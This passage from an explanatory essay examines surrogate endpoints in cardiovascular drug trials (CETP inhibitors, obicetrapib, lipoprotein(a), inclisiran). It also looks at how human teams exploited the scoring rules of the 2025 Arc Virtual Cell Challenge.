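Apolipoprotein B (apoB) may explain more than either kind of cholesterol. Each LDL particle carries one molecule of apoB, as do a few related kinds of particle, so apoB indicates the number of particles. LDL cholesterol measures only the cholesterol inside LDL particles, which a drug can reduce without reducing the number of particles. Brian Ference and colleagues tested this explanation in 2017, using genetic data from 102,837 people in 14 studies, according to NEJM Clinician. Variants that weaken CETP were associated with a lower risk, in line with the reduction in apoB. But in people who also had variants that mimic a statin, apoB fell by less than LDL cholesterol did, and most of the expected benefit was missing. Most patients in the CETP trials were taking statins, so this could help explain the weak results.

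Not every genetic analysis finds HDL cholesterol irrelevant. *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), a poster from the maker of a newer CETP inhibitor, attributes the protection from low CETP activity to lower LDL cholesterol, not higher HDL cholesterol. But Schmidt and colleagues put both into one model and found that HDL cholesterol was the likelier route for CETP. Their estimate for apoB suggested a benefit but was too imprecise to be conclusive. Such a model has to include every route from the protein to the disease, which is a stronger assumption than the simpler method needs, and there were so few usable variants near the CETP gene that they could include only two routes at a time.

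### Whether the drugs failed or the target did

Schmidt and colleagues argue that CETP is a sound drug target, because anacetrapib, which blocks it, reduced coronary events, and the other three CETP-blocking drugs probably failed for separate reasons: dalcetrapib blocked CETP too weakly, torcetrapib had a harmful side effect, and the evacetrapib trial was too short. To estimate the effects of a drug that acts only on CETP, they used variants in or near the CETP gene that lower the amount of the protein. Each 1 µg/ml reduction was associated with 5% lower odds of coronary heart disease and 31% higher odds of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease.

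The case is strongest for torcetrapib. The genetic variants were associated with slightly lower blood pressure, whereas torcetrapib raised it, so the rise probably didn't come from blocking CETP. But anacetrapib and evacetrapib also raised blood pressure, though by less. It would be surprising if three of the four drugs had raised it for unrelated reasons, when the genetic evidence pointed to no such rise.

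Evacetrapib might well have worked given more time, because it changes cholesterol almost identically to anacetrapib, whose benefit appeared only after two years. The company stopped the evacetrapib trial for futility after a median of 26 months. REVEAL, the anacetrapib trial, ran for 49 months, and over a further 2.3 years of follow-up, when patients knew which treatment they had received, the reduction in major coronary events reached 20%. Schmidt and colleagues compared short trials with REVEAL and found no significant difference in the effect on cardiovascular disease. However, the short trials' estimate ranged from a 57% reduction in the odds to a 48% increase, which is too imprecise to support or rule out the timing explanation.

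### Obicetrapib

A fifth CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, is now on the European market. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, presents it as a drug for lowering LDL cholesterol, and raising HDL cholesterol is no longer the aim. *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) reports BROADWAY, a trial of 2,530 patients whose main result was a 29.9% fall in LDL cholesterol after 84 days.

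*Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) gives the latest figures on heart attacks and deaths, adding 354 patients with an inherited form of high cholesterol. Over one year, 3.9% of patients on obicetrapib had a coronary death, heart attack, ischaemic stroke or procedure to reopen an artery, compared with 5.0% on placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.11. The drug might therefore cut the rate of these events by almost half or raise it by about a tenth. In the second six months alone, the ratio was 0.60, which was barely statistically significant. This is consistent with a benefit that takes time to appear, but comparing more periods and outcomes makes it more likely that one of them looks good by chance.

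In the same analysis, patients' levels of LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, apoB and lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, were all associated with their rate of events. The drug changed all four at once, so these correlations within the trial can't show which change mattered. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) reports a further analysis that attributes 84.5% of the observed benefit to LDL cholesterol and lipoprotein(a) together. But the benefit itself may not be real, and the figure is valid only if nothing else confounds the relationship between those levels and heart disease.

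In July 2026, the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) recommended approving obicetrapib and stated its benefit as lower LDL cholesterol. It lists high blood pressure among the most common side effects, which deserves attention because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, but it doesn't give the rate on placebo. The European Commission approved the drug in September. The company must still supply the final results of PREVAIL, a trial of clinical outcomes, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia* (2026).

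### Predictions and explanations

Most of the causal evidence on CETP arrived too late to count as a prediction. Pfizer stopped torcetrapib in 2006, six years before Voight's study. The apoB analysis appeared in 2017, after three of the drugs had failed, and Schmidt and colleagues published after the trials of all four had ended. The doubts about HDL cholesterol came before the results for evacetrapib and anacetrapib. But anyone who had switched to LDL cholesterol as the substitute endpoint in 2012 would have expected both drugs to work, and only one clearly did.

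Two results from November 2026 are fairer tests, because the genetic evidence came before the tr, results. Levels of lipoprotein(a) vary greatly between people, mainly because of their genes, and genetic studies had long suggested that high levels cause heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered these levels by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 patients but had no effect on cardiovascular events. The prediction from the genetic studies failed for these patients, at least over the length of the trial.

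Ray still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause. He suggests to Campbell that treatment may need to start before a person has heart disease, last longer, or go to patients with even higher levels or poorly controlled risk factors. These suggestions are reasonable because a gene variant acts from birth, while the patients in the trial already had diseased arteries and were receiving other treatments. An effect estimated from gene variants may therefore not carry over to such patients. Schmidt and colleagues had warned that genetic estimates predict the direction of a drug's effect more reliably than its size. But if the theory can be revised after each trial to require a different age, dose or duration, no trial result can count against it.

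The second test, of inclisiran, had the opposite result. The drug lowers LDL cholesterol by reducing production of a protein called PCSK9. Schmidt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that genetic variants that lower PCSK9 are associated with 31% lower odds of coronary heart disease. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports that adding the drug to standard treatment reduced cardiovascular events. This result was easier to predict than the one for lipoprotein(a), because another drug that blocks PCSK9 had already prevented heart attacks and strokes.

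PREVAIL, a trial of the CETP inhibitor obicetrapib, has yet to report, so its result can be predicted in advance. Obicetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by about 30 mg/dL more than placebo. By Ray's rule of a 22% reduction in cardiovascular events for each 38 mg/dL, it should reduce events by about 18%. The benefit may be smaller if apoB is the better guide, since obicetrapib lowered apoB by 18 percentage points more than placebo, compared with 33 for LDL cholesterol. The trial has more than 9,500 patients, and NewAmsterdam Pharma expects interim results in the first quarter of 2027. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* reports that the company expects to complete the trial by the end of 2027 if it doesn't stop after the interim results.

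## A cell-biology competition and its scoring rules

In a public competition, many people search for the highest score on one fixed proxy, whereas a drug trial compares only a few treatments. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, ran the first Virtual Cell Challenge. Teams had to predict how suppressing one gene changes the activity of the other genes in a cell. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results and more than 300 made a final submission. The organisers' true objective was to get models that can stand in for laboratory experiments, and the leaderboard score was the proxy.

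### The task and the three scores

Arc used H1 cells, a line of human embryonic stem cells. It suppressed 300 genes, one at a time, with CRISPR interference, which stops a cell from reading a gene without cutting the DNA. For each suppressed gene it measured the activity of about 18,000 genes in roughly 1,000 cells. Roohani, Dobin and colleagues, in *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, describe assigning 150 of the suppressed genes to training, 50 to the live leaderboard and 100 to the final test. They grouped the genes by strength of effect and number of usable cells, then drew each set from every group, deliberately leaving almost no distribution shift between the training data and the 2025 test.

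Suppressing a gene usually changes most other genes very little. As giovannipalla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, points out, a model that always predicts the same cell can therefore look accurate. The organisers combined three scores:

- *Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the mistake over all genes.
- The *perturbation discrimination score* (PDS) compares the change predicted for one suppressed gene with the changes measured for all N of them. If the right one is the r-th closest, the score is 1 − (r − 1)/N. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all genes.
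- The *differential expression score* (DES) starts from a statistical test that lists the genes whose activity differs from that in untreated control cells. It is the share of the measured list that also appears on the predicted list. If the predicted list is too long, only its largest changes count.

A participant, nathanlapierre731428, describes in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* how the organisers combined these scores into one number. They rescaled each score so that a baseline that predicts the average training effect for every gene got 0 and a perfect prediction got 1. They then replaced negative values with 0 and took the mean.

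Suppose a cell has only three measured genes. Suppressing gene A changes them by +4, −4 and 0, suppressing B by 0, 0 and +1, and suppressing C by −3, +1 and +2. The average training effect is zero, and every predicted change passes the statistical test.

| Prediction for A | DES | PDS | MAE | Combined score | Combined score if negative values counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
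| +1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| +10, −10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| −4, +4, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The prediction in the second row has the right pattern, but its effects are too small. Its distance from A's true effect is 6 and from B's only 3, because B's effect is also small. Multiplying the prediction by 10 makes A the closest, at 12 against 21 for B. The average error doubles, but the combined score rises. Multiplying by 100 would give the same score of 0.67, because once the MAE is worse than the baseline, further increases don't lower the score. The prediction in the last row has every direction wrong but still gets a perfect score on DES, which depends only on which genes change.

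### Transforming the output

The third-placed team analysed this effect during the competition. *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that PDS is highly sensitive to the choice of distance and to the scale of the predictions. When the predictions are very large, their sizes no longer affect the ranking, which depends only on how far each measured effect goes in the predicted directions. The team then multiplied its predictions by a factor tuned on the training data.

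Nathanlapierre731428 reports that the winning entry's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's and was still the lowest in the top ten. Those entries may have learned something about which genes respond, but the values they predicted were not plausible for cells.

DES had a different weakness. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, another participant, claudiachu99, noticed that some genes were on the measured list for up to about 100 of the 150 training suppressions, and that most of them are very active in untreated cells. Some teams had submitted their control cells as raw molecule counts and their predicted cells as logarithms. A count of 1,000 becomes 6.9 on the logarithmic scale, which looks like a 145-fold fall, while a count of 10 becomes 2.4, which looks like about a fourfold fall. Every gene then appears to change, and DES keeps the most active ones because they appear to change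 most.

The organisers updated their software to reject such mismatches. Claudiachu99 then got the same result another way, by setting the control cells close to zero and predicting the same average cell for every suppressed gene. This prediction contained no information about which gene had been suppressed. It was too late to try it on the leaderboard, but it gave a DES of 0.32 on the training data. nathanlapierre731428 split the real cells for each suppressed gene into two halves, used one half to "predict" the other, and got about 0.39. A full repeat of the experiment would probably score higher, because half as many cells give a noisier list. Even so, the comparison suggests that the trick came close to the practical maximum.

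gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, relays reports from the competition's forum that such transformations multiplied scores several times over, and that transformed random data sometimes beat the leading models. These are second-hand reports without figures. The DES trick makes them believable, since it needs no model of the cell at all.

A milder transformation may not have been meant as a trick. DES requires many cells per suppressed gene, and a model that predicts only an average cell can supply them by repeating that cell, as the winning team did. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) calculate how repetition affects the statistical test. Suppose a gene's predicted activity is higher than its activity in 70 of 100 control cells. With one predicted cell, the result is only 0.69 standard deviations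 from what chance would give. With a hundred copies, it is 7.62 times as far away, at about 5.2 standard deviations, and the gene looks certain to have changed, because the test treats the copies as independent cells.

Panagopoulos and colleagues tested six datasets, including the 2025 Challenge data, and found that 67.1% of all combinations of suppressed and measured genes counted as significant. DES limits the effect on its score by cutting the predicted list to the length of the measured one. Precision, a related score without that limit, was much less stable. When they raised the number of genes included in it from 50 to as many as 4,000, the top-ranked method changed in 86.7% of comparisons.

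All these transformations set the proxy directly, like the dye in the nursery. This is the causal kind of Goodhart failure, and it is also the adversarial kind where entrants did it on purpose to win.

### The organisers' account and a defence

Arc Institute agrees with much of this. Almost all models had a worse MAE than the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores. Roohani and colleagues had described minimum thresholds meant to stop teams from sacrificing one score for another, but Arc acknowledges that submissions were not penalised for doing worse than the mean. It thought changing the rules drastically midway would be unfair. Arc also says that the effect of scale on PDS "isn't a bug per se", and that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on DES. The claim about DES is weaker, given what claudiachu99 achieved with one repeated cell.

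A team from the company BioMap Research won first prize. Its model combined a large pretrained network with simple statistics, including each gene's average activity and how often it had changed in the training data. The model thus used the same regularity that claudiachu99 had exploited, but as an ordinary input. Arc concluded that models do not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures.

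It also added a Generalist Prize, which ranked entries on seven measures and went to Altos Labs, another company. Only the 50 entries with the highest scores under the original rules were eligible, so a model with a lower PDS but more realistic predictions might not have qualified. One added measure was the correlation between predicted and measured changes from the control cells. *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction* (2026) shows that such correlations are too high when both changes are calculated by subtracting the same control average, because noise in that average affects both. If two unrelated profiles and the control average were all equally noisy, the correlation would be 0.5. Averaging over more control cells reduces this inflation.

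In *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), the biotechnology company Turbine, whose regression model came 15th, defends the scores as "not nearly as flawed as portrayed". It considers them a reasonable first attempt because nobody agrees on what a virtual cell is for, and different uses need different kinds of accuracy. It also says that teams scaled their predictions in ways that did not necessarily make them more biologically correct.

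Both points can be true, because much of the trouble came from how the organisers combined the scores. In the three-gene example, the cautious prediction beats the inflated one if negative values count. Nathanlapierre731428 calculates that all of the top 50 entries would then have had a negative total, below the naive baseline. But those teams made their predictions knowing that a bad MAE carried no penalty, and they would have submitted different predictions under other rules.

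### The number of cells

Another weakness was in the data. Arc told teams how many cells it had measured for each suppressed gene and the median number of RNA molecules per cell. Claudiachu99's team found that these two numbers predicted how many genes changed. For each gene on the leaderboard, they found the training gene with the most similar numbers and submitted a sample of that gene's cells. This gave a DES of 0.18 and a PDS of 0.56, where guessing gives a PDS of about 0.5. They did not use the identity of the suppressed gene. Most of the gain came from recognising suppressions that had almost no effect.

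Turbine, which placed third on the generalist leaderboard, also used cell counts in its model. Its paper *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) calls the number of cells a key contributor to that result.

The count could be informative for at least two reasons. Claudiachu99 suspects that suppressing an important gene harms or kills cells, so fewer are left to measure. If so, the damage causes both the low count and the changed gene activity, much as soil affected both greenness and yield.

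The cell count can also affect the measurement itself. Suppose suppression shifts a gene's activity by a tenth of a standard deviation, and there are plenty of control cells. With 100 treated cells, the shift is about 1 standard error and nobody would notice it. With 1,000, it is about 3 standard errors and may well get onto the list, although the cells respond identically in both cases. The estimated size of a change, by contrast, tends to be larger with fewer cells, because their average is noisier. Here the cell count is a cause of the proxy, so a rule that kept only causes of the measured response would keep it, even though it has no effect on the biology that the organisers wanted to predict.

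Changing the scoring formula would not remove this advantage, because a model that knows the cell count predicts the measured data better on almost any score. The data has to be corrected instead. Turbine's *Publications* describes uneven cell counts as a common error that researchers usually leave uncorrected, and reports that training on data normalised for cell count significantly improved its aggregate scores. This is probably because the model no longer had to fit differences caused by sample size, although corrected data can also simply be easier to predict.

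The count would be little help to the biologists the models are meant for, because they would use a model instead of an experiment and have no cells to count. They could enter a planned number, but that wouldn't show whether the suppression kills cells.

### Six new cell lines

The 2026 competition removed the training set. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of suppressing listed genes in six cell lines from different tissues. They saw each line's normal gene activity but no response to any suppression in it, and could train on any other data. The live leaderboard used three of the lines, and the final ranking used the other three and combined six scores. Arc said that a narrow scoring function encourages teams to optimise the score instead of the biology. Final submissions were due on 5 November, and Arc planned to announce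 the winners later that month.

Testing a model on a new cell line shows whether it can predict how the effect of suppressing a gene depends on the cell's state, which testing on held-out genes in one line cannot show. Suppose a gene has a backup that does the same job. Suppressing the gene changes little in a line where the backup is active, but disrupts hundreds of other genes in a line where the backup is silent. A model trained and tested on the first line never has to represent the backup. To predict the effect in the second line, it has to infer from that line's normal activity alone that the backup is silent. In terms of the transport formula, the model needs the effect of the suppression at each cell state, and its training data must include states similar enough to the new one.

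Many of the held-out genes of 2025 had also already been studied in other cell lines. Claudiachu99's team found 47 of the 50 leaderboard genes in a public experiment on another line, and copying the effects measured there gave a DES of 0.22. Nathanlapierre731428 came 38th with a regression based on the assumption that genes with similar effects in other lines would have similar effects in H1.

Arc considers an unseen cell type the harder test. Turbine's experience suggests the opposite. It finds that current models predict the effects of a known suppression in new samples quite well, but are less reliable when the suppression is new. Both views could be right if, for many genes, suppression has much the same effect in every cell line. But a model could then score well by predicting each gene's average effect across public datasets, so it is more informative to compare the model with that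 average on the genes whose effects differ most between lines.

Even a model that won this comparison might have the mechanism wrong. Suppose suppressing gene A lowers the activity of B and C, and suppressing B lowers C. A might act on C only through B, or it might also act on C directly. Both graphs can reproduce all the measurements, because suppressing B shows what happens to C when B is almost absent, not when B is at the intermediate level that results from suppressing A. But a drug that restores B in cells lacking A would bring C back to normal under the first graph and only partly under the second. Richens and Everitt's theorems also require a far wider set of changes than single suppressions in six cell lines before good decisions imply a causal model.

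*Virtual Cells as Causal World Models* (Callahan, Beckwith and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks for virtual cells reward pattern matching and rarely test responses to interventions. The criticism about interventions does not apply to the Challenge, where every measured response follows one. The paper's proposed tests of counterfactual consistency and agreement with known mechanisms would still go further than the Challenge's scores.

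In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang test this more directly by feeding the predictions of four models, including one of Arc's, to four algorithms that reconstruct causal networks from data. They conclude that the models exaggerate the effects of suppression and make the networks harder to recover. PDS rewarded exaggerated effects in 2025, but most of these models predate the competition, so its scoring rules can't be the general cause of the exaggeration.
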